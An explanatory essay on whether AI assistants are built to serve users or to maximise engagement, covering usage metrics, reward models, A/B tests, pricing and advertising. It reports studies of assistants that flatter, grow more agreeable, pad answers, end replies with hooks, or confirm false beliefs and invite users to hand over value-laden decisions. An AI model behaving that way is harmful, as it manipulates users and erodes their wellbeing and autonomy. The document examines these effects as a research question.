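# Designing AI assistants for users' interests or for engagement

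## What engagement means for an AI assistant

An AI assistant is a conversational system, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers questions and carries out tasks. The industry uses "engagement" to mean measured use. A company can design its assistant to maximize engagement or to serve its users' interests. These goals often coincide, since people go back to tools that help them. They conflict when the better advice is to use the assistant less, such as by taking a break, doing the task unaided, asking a colleague or stopping altogether.

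Suppose a project manager has an assistant draft every work email. A few weeks ago, she told it that she wants to write better without help. Now she pastes in a message from a supplier and asks for a reply. The assistant could write only the draft, as she asked, or write it and mention her goal. It could offer to comment on her own first attempt, which would serve the goal but take ten minutes she may not have. It could also decline, but few people would accept that. Requests for help with writing are common. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, which summarises an analysis from mid-2025, reports that writing accounts for 52% of the work messages that people in management send.

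The right reply depends on how much she meant what she said, how rushed she is and how much this email matters. A human assistant would also find this hard to judge. When a company decides how its assistant should behave, the data it can easily see are usage counts.

### Measures of use

Most engagement counts are based on the session, a stretch of activity that ends after a set idle period. In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) set that period at 30 minutes for Microsoft's search engine Bing. A company can then measure how long sessions last, how many messages they contain and how many days a person was active. A study of the mental-health chatbot Ash, *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026), recorded all of these for each participant's first four weeks, and capped every session at 120 minutes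 because people leave apps open.

Daily active users are the different people who use a product on a given day. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) uses a weekly version, which counts anyone who has sent a message in the past seven days. Retention is the share of users still using the product after a given period, and it can be defined narrowly. *Sports Agent* (2026), a paper on a chat system for data analysis, counts only people who return exactly seven days after their first active day, so someone who comes back on days six and eight does not count.

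The same product can score high on one of these measures and low on another. Suppose the manager has ten emails to write in a five-day week, spaced so that each would be a separate session, and compare three versions of her assistant, using invented figures. The drawn-out version asks questions and offers variants, taking six messages and twelve minutes per email. She finds this tiresome and uses it for only three emails, on two days. The one-reply version produces a usable draft from a single message in two minutes, so she uses it for all ten. The coaching version has commented for two months on drafts she wrote herself, and she now brings it one awkward email a week.

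| In one week | Drawn-out | One-reply | Coaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per session | 12 | 2 | 8 |
| Sessions | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Messages | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Total minutes | 36 | 20 | 8 |
| Active days | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Weekly active user? | yes | yes | yes |

The drawn-out version scores highest on session length, messages and total time. The one-reply version scores highest on sessions and active days, because finishing the job at once shortened each session and brought her back more often. Only the coaching version did what she said she wanted, yet it scores lowest on almost every measure, and the weekly count of active users does not distinguish it from the others.

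Something like this happened at Bing. A bug in an experiment gave some users very poor search results, and Kohavi and colleagues report that queries per user then rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again, and the ads looked better next to bad results. To make sense of it they split the monthly total into parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

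They concluded that Bing should aim for more sessions per user, on the assumption that satisfied people come back, and fewer queries per session, as long as people still finish what they came to do. This is a sensible rule for a search engine, since few people want to get better at finding bus times without help. Under the same rule, the manager would get the one-reply version and never write an email herself.

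*Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) is a newer attempt at Microsoft to measure success more directly. It examines "good abandonment", where a person reads an AI-written answer on the results page and leaves satisfied without clicking anything. Trained judges reviewed recordings of whole sessions and rated 53.2% of the 1,895 searches that ended without a click as successful, in a sample that deliberately over-represented difficult sessions. Leaving early is therefore very weak evidence, by itself, of whether a search succeeded. But the judges inferred success from what happened on the screen and did not ask the searchers, so the manager's instant draft would presumably count as a success too.

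Growth figures have the same ambiguity. OpenAI found that six months after signing up, people send 50% more messages a day than they did at the start and have tried twice as many kinds of task. Some of them have surely found new uses for the product, but others may now rely on it for things they used to do themselves, such as writing emails.

### Training from ratings, and A/B tests

Measured use can affect an assistant at two points: while the company trains the model, and when it chooses which version to release.

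A language model first learns to predict text, which does not make it an assistant. To get from one to the other, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors. The contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained the model to imitate them. Next, contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. The reward model gives each answer a single score, r. The usual formula turns a gap between two scores into a probability:

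P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

An answer that scores one point higher than another should be preferred about 73% of the time. Finally, the team adjusted the assistant over many rounds so that its answers earned higher scores. The score served as the reward signal, the number that training pushes a model to raise. Contractors preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of an ordinary model more than 100 times its size. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) treats the method as one part of what is now a longer process, which also includes practice on problems whose answers a computer can check.

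Ouyang and colleagues specified that the model had learned mostly the preferences of their contractors and researchers. A contractor who compares two drafts of the manager's reply can tell which is the better email, but can't know whether the manager will write the next one alone.

Companies also collect ratings from users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like an answer among the things the company's reward signals are meant to measure. At one point, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

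A reward signal can also be a prediction of how much people will use an assistant. Zheng, Wu and colleagues at ByteDance (2026) report in *IceBreaker for Conversational Agents* that roughly 20% of people who opened the company's assistant left without starting a conversation. They trained a model to read summaries of a person's earlier sessions and write opening questions to tap on. They rewarded it for a varied list of questions that the person seemed likely to tap and to follow with more sessions. This changed the suggestions on the opening screen but not the assistant's answers.

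The ByteDance team then ran an A/B test for more than a month, giving randomly chosen users different versions of the product and comparing the results. Because the versions were assigned at random, any difference too large to be luck came from the product. The new opening questions raised active days by 1.84 per thousand, or about one extra day for every 540. That is tiny for any one person, but the product has hundreds of millions of users.

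Tests of this kind are routine. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, reports that platforms with over ten million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year. Most last two weeks or less, which is too short to show whether a user's writing has improved. A typical problem is to use a week of clicks, comments and return visits to predict daily active users six months later, and the paper suggests that chatbot makers may face a similar one. OpenAI runs A/B tests of new ChatGPT models with a small number of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and "usage patterns". A company could therefore keep every measure of use out of its reward signal and still end up favouring use, by releasing whichever version people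 used most in the test.

### Developer, operator and interface

The reply the manager gets depends on more than the model. The developer, the company that trained the model, decides how it should behave in general. An operator, a business that builds its own product on another company's model, also gives the model instructions. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), the document that guides the training of Anthropic's models, names Anthropic, operators and end users as the parties whose wishes Claude has to weigh. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which instructions from OpenAI, "developers" (its word for operators) and users have different levels of authority, and the model follows the higher level when they conflict.

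If the manager's assistant is built into an email program, the maker of that program is the operator. The maker may have told the model to offer a complete draft every time, and the manager might never see that instruction.

The interface, meaning the screen, buttons and stored settings around the model, also affects what an assistant does. OpenAI says that its Model Spec, the company's published rules for model behaviour, covers the model but leaves out much of the product, including memory, custom instructions and monitoring. If the manager's email program keeps no memory of past conversations, the model that drafts Tuesday's reply has no record that she ever stated a goal. The interface can also advise people to use the assistant less without involving the model's judgment, as when a pop-up suggests a break during long ChatGPT sessions. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025)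 announced this pop-up and said the company looks more at whether people return than at how long they stay. When an assistant fails to mention a user's goal, an outsider often cannot tell whether the training, the operator or the interface is responsible.

### From feeds to assistants

Concern about products designed to increase use predates chatbots and developed in response to social media feeds. Feed software predicts how likely a user is to click, like, comment on or share each post, and ranks the posts accordingly. Sigerson and colleagues collect several cases in which the option that produced more engagement at first produced less later. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with weaker filters against clickbait and similar material. After a month those users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. In another experiment, Facebook sent people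 only the more relevant notifications. Time spent fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the comparison group.

Most of the workshop's participants thought such reversals were rare, and probably over-reported because they make good stories. At Netflix, the decision a team would make after two weeks matched the decision it would make after two months in 95% of experiments. If reversals were the general pattern, a patient company would serve its users just by pursuing long-run use. Even in the Facebook cases, though, the eventual rise or fall was still in use.

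Tristan Harris argued that use was the wrong measure of a product. According to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *How do you ethically steer the thoughts and actions*, he spent three years at Google as a design ethicist and left in 2016 to work on a non-profit campaign called Time Well Spent. He later co-founded the Center for Humane Technology. While at Google, he proposed a certification scheme, like the organic label on food, that would rate products by time well spent instead of time spent; Data & Society's *Databite No. 58* announced a talk on the idea. In Stanford eCorner's *An Arms Race for Your Attention* (2017), he advised looking past a company's stated mission to what it is beholden to. Fortune (2018) reported that he told an audience that behind every app are "1,000 engineers" trying to keep people using it.

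Companies adopted the phrase "time well spent" more readily than Harris's argument. Apple and Google added screen-time features to their phones in 2018. Wolverton reported in *One of the tech industry's leading critics* that Harris welcomed these features but thought they ignored the underlying problem. Quartz's *Technology's "Time Well Spent" movement has lost its meaning* describes his view that this problem was advertising, and that addictive design was one of its results. Sherwood News' *ChatGPT says maybe you should spend less time on ChatGPT* compared ChatGPT's break reminders, introduced in 2025, to the same movement.

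An assistant differs from a feed in that it composes each reply, while a feed mostly arranges what other people have posted. Training can therefore adjust an assistant's warmth, its readiness to agree and the question it ends on. Liesl Yearsley ran the chatbot company Cognea from 2007 to 2014. In *We Need to Talk About the Power of AI to Manipulate Humans*, published in MIT Technology Review, she wrote that people spoke to its automated agents for longer than to human staff in the same role. She also wrote that when the company wanted more engagement, it could take users from a few seconds to an hour or more a day. This is one executive's recollection, without published data, and the systems were far cruder than today's.

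Users may also tell an assistant what they are trying to do. The manager stated her goal, whereas the software behind a feed has to infer goals from clicks. This information can be used to serve the user's interests or to increase engagement. ByteDance's opening questions, for example, draw on a person's past conversations to start another one.

An assistant can also give advice about its own use. The closest thing on a phone was a timer. If the manager asks whether she relies on her assistant too much, it can answer, and it can raise the subject unprompted when she pastes in the supplier's email.

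## What users choose, what they say they want, and what is good for them

A company that wants its assistant to serve the manager needs a way to tell what her interests are. Her revealed preference is what her behaviour suggests she wants. She pastes in every email, so she seems to want drafts. Her stated interest is a goal or limit she has said she wants the assistant to respect, in her case learning to write without help. Her reflective preference is what she would want after informed and unhurried thought, though she may never have thought about the matter that way. Her well-being is how well her life goes, whether or not she asked for what improves it.

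What users choose, what they say they want, and what is good for them can all conflict, though the manager's case does not show every conflict clearly. Another example is a teacher who lives alone, has to get up at six, and talks to an assistant in bed until about one most nights. The cases below vary the details of both examples to show one conflict between each pair.

| What conflicts | Case |
|---|---|
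| Revealed preference and stated interest | The manager has said she wants to write unaided, and she asks for a draft of every email. |
| Revealed and reflective preference | The teacher keeps replying until one. When he thinks it over at the weekend, he wishes he had stopped at eleven. |
| Revealed preference and well-being | The teacher has never thought of his late nights as a problem, but he is short of sleep and loses his temper in class. |
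| Stated interest and reflective preference | The manager set her goal after a colleague mocked one of her emails. With more thought, she would decide that her writing is fine and her time is better spent on her team. |
| Stated interest and well-being | The teacher has told the assistant never to mention the time, and he sleeps worse for it. |
| Reflective preference and well-being | The teacher is using the assistant to research a novel. Knowing exactly what the late nights cost his health, he would still choose to finish it. |

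Philosophers disagree about the last row. Some hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they would want if fully informed, and on that view the novel is good for the teacher by definition. Others count health or happiness separately, so on their view he can knowingly choose something worse for him.

Companies record behaviour automatically and can ask people for their goals, but nobody can observe a reflective preference directly, so researchers use substitutes. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes "reflective endorsement", which is how far a person still supports a course of events when judging it by the preferences they hold at the end. But the assistant may have changed those preferences along the way. If a year of late-night conversations has left the teacher with little interest in going out, he may look back on the year with approval.

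Another substitute is regret. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), a paper on social media, treats regret as a person's own later judgment that their self-control failed. It cites an analysis of more than 34,000 phone screenshots, in which people strayed from what they had opened the phone to do in about 60% of sessions, and regret was highest when they did. It also notes that people regret their actions more in the short run and their failures to act more in the long run. So the teacher may regret last night's conversation by the next morning, while the manager could take years to regret that she never learned to write.

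People's behaviour is sometimes a better guide to their preferences than what they say. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), Lai, Buçinca and colleagues showed 50 people pairs of imagined work emails and asked which one they would rather have an AI draft. The emails differed in urgency, the effort needed to write them, the sender's importance and whether they were routine. Effort predicted the choices fairly well, with a correlation of 0.60, and urgency did not predict them at all. Yet participants, on average, ranked urgency as most important. A rule based on the weights participants said they gave the factors predicted 57.7% of choices, compared with 58.9% for a rule that weighted all four equally and 61.3% for one based on participants' behaviour.

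These gaps are small, and participants had ranked urgency only slightly above effort (2.06 against 2.18, where 1 is the top rank). The result is also limited as evidence about the manager, because Lai and colleagues compared people's choices with their explanations of those choices. When the manager stated her goal, she was describing something she wants to change, not explaining why she asks for drafts. Further evidence that she asks for drafts does not show that she didn't mean what she said.

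### A model of one user with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a mathematical model of how behaviour can mislead a company about its users. They begin with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right. The platform in the model is like a well-meaning host. It can measure only how long users stay, but its sole aim is to make them happy, so the problems that follow don't come from a profit motive.

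Each user in the model has an impulsive self and a deliberate self, which the authors call "system 1" and "system 2". The user works through a series of items, which in the paper are posts or videos. To apply the model to the teacher, let each item be one exchange with the assistant, meaning a message and its reply. Four quantities then matter:

- **Value (v)** is the average benefit that the deliberate self gets from an exchange while it is still interested.
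- **The outside option (W)** is what the same few minutes would be worth if he spent them on something else, such as sleep.
- **Span (q)** is the probability, after each exchange, that the deliberate self still has something to gain from another.
- **Moreishness (p)** is the probability that an exchange hooks the impulsive self, so that the user goes on to the next one without deciding to.

A session has two phases. As long as the deliberate self is interested, it gains v − W per exchange, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) exchanges on average. Once it has had enough, the user still can't leave until an exchange fails to hook the impulsive self. That takes another p/(1 − p) exchanges on average, each of which brings no benefit and costs W. Adding the two phases together gives:

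expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The deliberate self also decides whether to open the product, knowing what is likely to happen. If expected welfare is negative, it stays away, and both quantities are zero.

Now suppose W is 1 and the teacher's assistant starts with a value of 2, a span of 0.8 and no moreishness. The teacher's sessions last five exchanges on average and his welfare is 5. The company then tries ending each reply with a teasing question. The question adds no value, but half the time he answers it without thinking, so p rises to 0.5. He now stays for six exchanges on average and his welfare falls to 4. The table compares this with other changes the company might make, again with invented figures.

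| Version | p | q | v | Expected exchanges | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Teasing question | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Stronger tease | 0.75 | 0.8 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Strongest tease | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| More to talk about | 0 | 0.875 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Padded answers | 0 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 10 | 3 |

The company sees only the number of exchanges. The stronger tease and the version with more to talk about both produce eight, but the teacher's welfare is 2 with the first and 8 with the second. If the company keeps strengthening the tease, his sessions get longer until he stops opening the assistant, which the authors call going "cold turkey". They prove that when moreishness is all a platform can change, the setting with the longest sessions leaves the user with zero welfare. In this example, that setting is p = 5/6, which produces sessions of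 ten exchanges.

The padded version harms him without any hook. He stays longer because it takes longer to get what he came for, as it did for the manager with the drawn-out version of her email assistant. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, hooks and padding are the only two ways the option with the longest sessions can be worse for the user than another available option. Compared with the option that is best for the user, it has either higher moreishness (a hook) or higher span together with lower value (padding).

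Increasing moreishness is not always worse for the user, because what attracts the impulsive self may also please the deliberate one. Suppose the closing question also makes the conversation more interesting, so that v equals 2 + p. The teacher's welfare then rises from 5 to 6.5 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, but falls to 5.75 when p is 0.75 and to 0.5 when p is 0.9, at which point he stays for 14 exchanges. He would therefore lose some welfare if a company banned closing questions, or if it kept adding them for as long as sessions grew.

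#### When engagement is a good guide

Engagement remains a good guide in the model if nothing on offer is very moreish and everything on offer has about the same value per exchange. Longer sessions then mostly mean that people still have something to gain. The authors also work out how much a user can lose under these conditions. If p is never above some small number α, and v is always within β of a typical value v₀, then a company that simply picks the longest sessions costs the user at most

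2β × (length of the session that is best for the user) + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

If α and β are both 0.05, the typical value is 2 and the best session lasts five exchanges, the loss is at most about 0.6 out of a total welfare of about 5. A translation tool probably meets the condition on moreishness, since few people keep translating on impulse.

A company can also look for signs of whether span or moreishness is greater in its product. It can survey people after their sessions to see whether satisfaction rises or falls with session length. In the model, once sessions are long enough, satisfaction rises with length if span exceeds moreishness and falls if moreishness exceeds span. The company can also count how many people open the product at all, because high moreishness lengthens sessions but drives some people away. Finally, it can suggest a break during a session. People with more to gain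 will carry on, while those who are merely hooked get a chance to leave, so many departures just after the break suggest high moreishness. OpenAI could in principle interpret the effects of ChatGPT's break reminders this way.

The model probably understates the harm to someone like the teacher. In the model, the deliberate self foresees how long it will be stuck, so the user never does worse, on average, than by staying away. A real person who expects ten minutes every night and stays for two hours could do much worse. The model also assumes, without argument, that the deliberate self's preferences are the person's actual ones, which someone who values spontaneity might dispute.

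The model fits the manager badly. She gets a good draft and leaves, so impulse is not keeping her in the conversation. Under Kleinberg and colleagues' formulas, she would therefore count as a satisfied user, and her engagement would be a good guide to her welfare. But she loses practice, and the loss builds up over months, while users in the model stay the same from one session to the next.

### Ranking by engagement and by stated preference on Twitter

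Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether what people do on Twitter differs from what they say they want. Like other feeds, Twitter ranked posts by predicted engagement, which included replying, retweeting and lingering on a post for two minutes. The company's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this ranking than with a plain list of recent posts, which meant that they wanted the ranking by the standard of revealed preference.

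In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and they also gathered the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Participants read both sets mixed in random order and said how each post made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

Overall, users slightly preferred the posts picked by Twitter's ranking to recent posts, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of the typical spread of the answers). For political posts, however, the ranking's picks scored 0.18 standard deviations lower than the recent ones. The ranking's picks were also angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Engagement was therefore a poor guide to which political posts people said they wanted, and a weak but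 usable guide for other posts.

The team then built a third timeline from each person's answers. They scored every post 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no, and kept the ten highest of the roughly twenty. People were bound to prefer this timeline, but it also contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's version, and more happiness. It had fewer political attacks on the reader's own side, but about as many on the other side. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile posts, they reduced hostility towards opponents as well, without filling the timeline with posts from the reader's own side.

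Asking people what they want thus fixed one problem but not another, at least in a pool of about twenty posts, half of which Twitter's ranking had chosen. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the team surveyed each timeline at a single moment. A bigger limitation here is that a yes or no given just after reading a post is itself a fairly quick reaction, more like a thumbs-up click on a chatbot's answer than like the manager's goal.

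### How users rated risky conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a large study of Anthropic's assistant, includes thumbs-up clicks in its evidence. It defines a person as "disempowered" in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Researchers can rarely tell what someone's values are from a transcript, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, meaning signs that a conversation could lead to it.

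They examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model first set aside those with no bearing on the question, such as routine technical work. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of three forms of potential:

- In reality distortion, Claude encourages false beliefs. A severe case would be confirming a user's delusion about a government plot.
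- In value judgment distortion, the user leaves moral questions to Claude. Someone who says they trust only Claude's ethical guidance would count as severe.
- In action distortion, the user hands over decisions that depend on their values, and in severe cases does so across many parts of life.

The model's grades were within one step of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-step scale.

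Severe cases were rare. In its summary of the study, Anthropic put them at roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were far more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each form. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. The teacher would be at higher risk if he asked Claude whether his sister is manipulating him and then sent her the message it drafted.

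The grading scheme mostly wouldn't count the manager as disempowered, because it treats help with low-stakes tasks as harmless. The paper also states that losing a skill is not disempowering in itself, giving the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS. Its figures therefore don't show how many people are in her position.

Some users had visibly acted on what Claude told them. In 0.018% of conversations, there were signs that users had acted against their own values, typically by sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted. Many regretted it at once, saying things like "I should have listened to my own intuition". In another 0.048%, users had adopted false beliefs and usually kept them. Both figures are probably too low, because people who regret a message have little reason to come back and tell Claude.

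The team applied the same grading to more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three forms, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average when there were signs that the user had already acted against their own values, but it was still above average when the user had adopted false beliefs. Users seem to give lower ratings for this sort of harm only once they have noticed it.

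People who leave ratings may differ from those who don't, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Perhaps people in distress are more grateful for any help. The same pattern appeared in every subject area, though, so the mix of topics is less likely to explain it.

They also tested whether training would push an assistant in this direction. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to select among them. Increasing the number of answers to select from barely changed the share of selected answers that were disempowering. The reward model therefore did not share the bias in users' raw ratings, but it did not correct the behaviour either.

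*Position* (2026), a paper arguing for language models optimized for well-being, attributes the problem to the timing of feedback. Training counts an answer as a success if the user endorses it at the end of the turn, before its effects appear. The paper proposes measuring later outcomes instead, such as regret and progress towards the user's goals.

### Are adults' choices the best evidence of their interests?

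One could reply that this underrates people's ability to judge what is good for them. The teacher knows how lonely his evenings are and what else he could do with them, while the company that makes his assistant does not. If he keeps talking until one in the morning, perhaps the companionship is worth the lost sleep to him. Sharma and colleagues allow that the high ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer", and Anthropic stresses that users actively ask for the scripts and verdicts they get. Someone worn out by a family quarrel may reasonably want to be told what to write.

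Users' choices carry information that an outsider lacks. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with a person or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. Only those who had chosen the AI rated its support as better than a human's. Earlier studies had found that AI support generally scored as well as human support or better. A company that relied on those studies to give everyone an AI would have served those who preferred a person poorly.

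Studies of shopping provide similar evidence. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment in which Donnelly and colleagues estimated that personalized product rankings made customers substantially better off than a standard list of bestsellers. But economists usually estimate such gains from what people buy, so this evidence depends partly on the assumption that people's choices reveal their interests.

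Using a product can change what people choose. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, talking to the AI made participants more willing to choose it again, including those who had wanted to talk to a person. In a 28-day study with OpenAI, 981 people had short daily conversations with an AI. Their preferences shifted towards AI and away from people, but only when the conversations became personal. If people prefer an assistant because they have used it, their preference is weak evidence that using it was good for them.

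This could still be ordinary learning. A person who tries an AI reluctantly and finds it better than expected has a good reason to pick it next time. Learning would be a less convincing explanation if people came to want the AI more while enjoying it less.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of that. The researchers had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People who had the warm versions also grew sadder about ending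 their conversations, and their emotional and social health was no better than that of people who had the cold ones.

Judging by each person's trend over the month, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. That includes people who used the cold versions, and the warm versions produced only about one more such person per 23 users than the cold ones did. "Wanting" here meant sadness when a conversation ended, which rose mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Liking and wanting rose or fell together for 63% of participants, so wanting the chatbot more was a reasonable sign of enjoying it for most people, but not for a sizeable minority.

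An assistant can also earn approval by becoming more agreeable. Zewe's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes an experiment at MIT and Penn State in which 38 people talked to a chatbot for two weeks. Four of the five models the researchers tested became more agreeable when they had access to a person's conversations. If the teacher's assistant agrees with him more in its sixth month than in its first, his growing satisfaction is weak evidence that it is helping him more.

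A more basic problem with deferring to adults' choices is that those choices conflict. The manager chose to tell her assistant about her goal, and a few weeks later she chose to paste in the supplier's email. An assistant that respects her choices still has to decide which one to act on. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the deliberate self always decides whether to open the product, but often doesn't decide whether to send one more message. That suggests giving more weight to a choice when the person had time to think, knew the likely consequences and had a real alternative. By that test, the manager's goal outweighs her decision to paste in the email, unless she set the goal carelessly or has since changed her mind. The test can also favour heavy use. If the teacher has thought about his late nights and wants to keep them, his choice passes, even if he is tired every morning.

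## How each way of charging rewards or penalises heavy use

If the teacher's AI assistant told him at eleven to go to bed, the company behind it would lose up to two hours of his messages. Whether that costs the company money depends on how it charges. It might sell a flat monthly subscription, show advertising, or charge for each message or unit of text, which is called metered billing. It might also offer a free tier to attract subscribers.

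Each message also costs the company money, because answering it takes time on expensive computers. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, a news report from early 2026, cites an estimate that OpenAI's computing cost more than $9 billion in 2025, against revenue of $20 billion.

### Flat subscriptions

Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and each message costs the company one cent to answer. These figures, like those in the worked examples below, are invented. Each extra message costs the company a cent and brings in no revenue. The teacher sends 60 messages a day, or 1,800 in a 30-day month, which cost $18 to answer, so the company makes $2 from him. If the assistant persuades him to stop earlier and he sends only 20 a day, the company makes $14.

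The risk is that he cancels. If a subscriber has the same chance of cancelling every month, then

expected profit from a subscriber = monthly profit / monthly cancellation rate

At a monthly cancellation rate of 5%, subscriptions last 20 months on average, so the teacher is worth $40 to the company at 60 messages a day and $280 at 20. Giving the advice would lose the company money only if it raised the cancellation rate above 35%, since $14 a month divided by 0.35 is $40.

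The manager is a lighter user, at 10 messages a day, and writing more of her own emails would cut that to 5. Monthly profit would rise only from $17 to $18.50, and a cancellation rate above about 5.4% would wipe out the gain. That could easily happen, because someone who uses an assistant half as much may wonder whether it is still worth $20. She might also switch to a cheaper plan. If it cost $8, the company would make $6.50 a month from her instead of $17.

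So a flat price gives the company a good reason to encourage the teacher to go to bed, but hardly any reason to help the manager write her own emails. An A/B test would also need roughly 40,000 subscribers in each group for a month to have a good chance of detecting a rise in cancellations from 5% to 5.4%. A large company has that many, but experiments typically last two weeks, by which time the fall in messages would be obvious but many of the cancellations would not yet have happened.

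Even where a flat price penalises heavy use, the company's interests can differ from the subscriber's. Counting only the fee and the cost of use, the company earns the most from a subscriber who pays $20 a month and never opens the app. It can save money by encouraging the teacher to go to bed, but also by giving him shorter answers from a cheaper model.

Companies can also cap use directly. If each message costs the company one cent, a subscriber who sends more than 2,000 a month, or about 67 a day, costs more than the subscription brings in. In July 2025 Anthropic announced weekly limits for Claude subscribers and estimated that the limits would affect fewer than 5% of them. A cap applies regardless of what the person is doing, so it can stop a programmer halfway through a job as easily as it stops the teacher at one in the morning. If a more expensive plan has a higher cap, the company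 also gains when people want more use than the cheaper plan allows.

### Advertising, metered billing and free tiers

Now suppose the company charges in other ways, and each message still costs it one cent. With advertising, a message brings in two cents on average, leaving a profit of one cent. With metered billing, the customer pays three cents a message, leaving a profit of two cents. The table shows the monthly profit from one person.

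| Messages a day | Flat subscription | Advertising | Metered billing | Free tier, before any upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | $2 | $18 | $36 | −$18 |
| 20 | $14 | $6 | $12 | −$6 |
| 10 | $17 | $3 | $6 | −$3 |
| 5 | $18.50 | $1.50 | $3 | −$1.50 |

Advising the teacher to go to bed costs the company $12 a month with advertising and $24 with metered billing, even if he remains a customer. The advice could still pay off in the long run if it kept him as a customer more than three times as long, but that seems unlikely.

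In this example, advertising and metered billing both give the company a reason to stretch the work over more messages, but they affect the user differently. If the manager pays three cents for every draft, she has a small reason to write the easy ones herself, whereas advertising gives her none. She can also see on her bill that the drawn-out version of her assistant, which takes six messages to write an email, costs six times as much as the one-reply version.

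Many of those customers are operators, who reach the developer's model through a connection called an API. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists "usage-based APIs" among the company's main sources of revenue, along with subscriptions, business contracts and advertising. Usage-based pricing can give the operator and the developer opposite interests. If the maker of the manager's email program pays the developer three cents a message and charges her a flat fee, it saves money whenever she writes an email herself, and the developer loses a sale.

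The company loses a cent on every message a free user sends. A subscriber like the manager is worth $340, so the company can afford to encourage a lot of free use. One more message a day costs it 30 cents a month, which is worth paying if it raises the chance that she subscribes by more than about one in 1,100. A subscriber like the teacher is worth only $40, so the extra message would have to raise his chance of subscribing by more than about one in 130. The company does best when free users come to depend on the assistant enough to pay for it and then use it moderately.

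### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. Ads can appear on the free plan and on Go, which cost $8 a month when it launched in the United States. More expensive plans have no ads. OpenAI does not show ads to users it identifies as under 18.

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) set out five principles in January. The first four are that advertising is meant to support the company's mission by widening access, that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, that advertisers never see conversations, and that users control how OpenAI uses their data for ads. The fifth is "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT", and it includes a promise to put trust and user experience ahead of revenue.

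The promise about time covers only one measure of engagement. Ads mostly appear below a response, so the number of chances to show one depends on how many responses people get rather than how long they spend. A company could keep the promise and still pursue more messages, sessions or active days.

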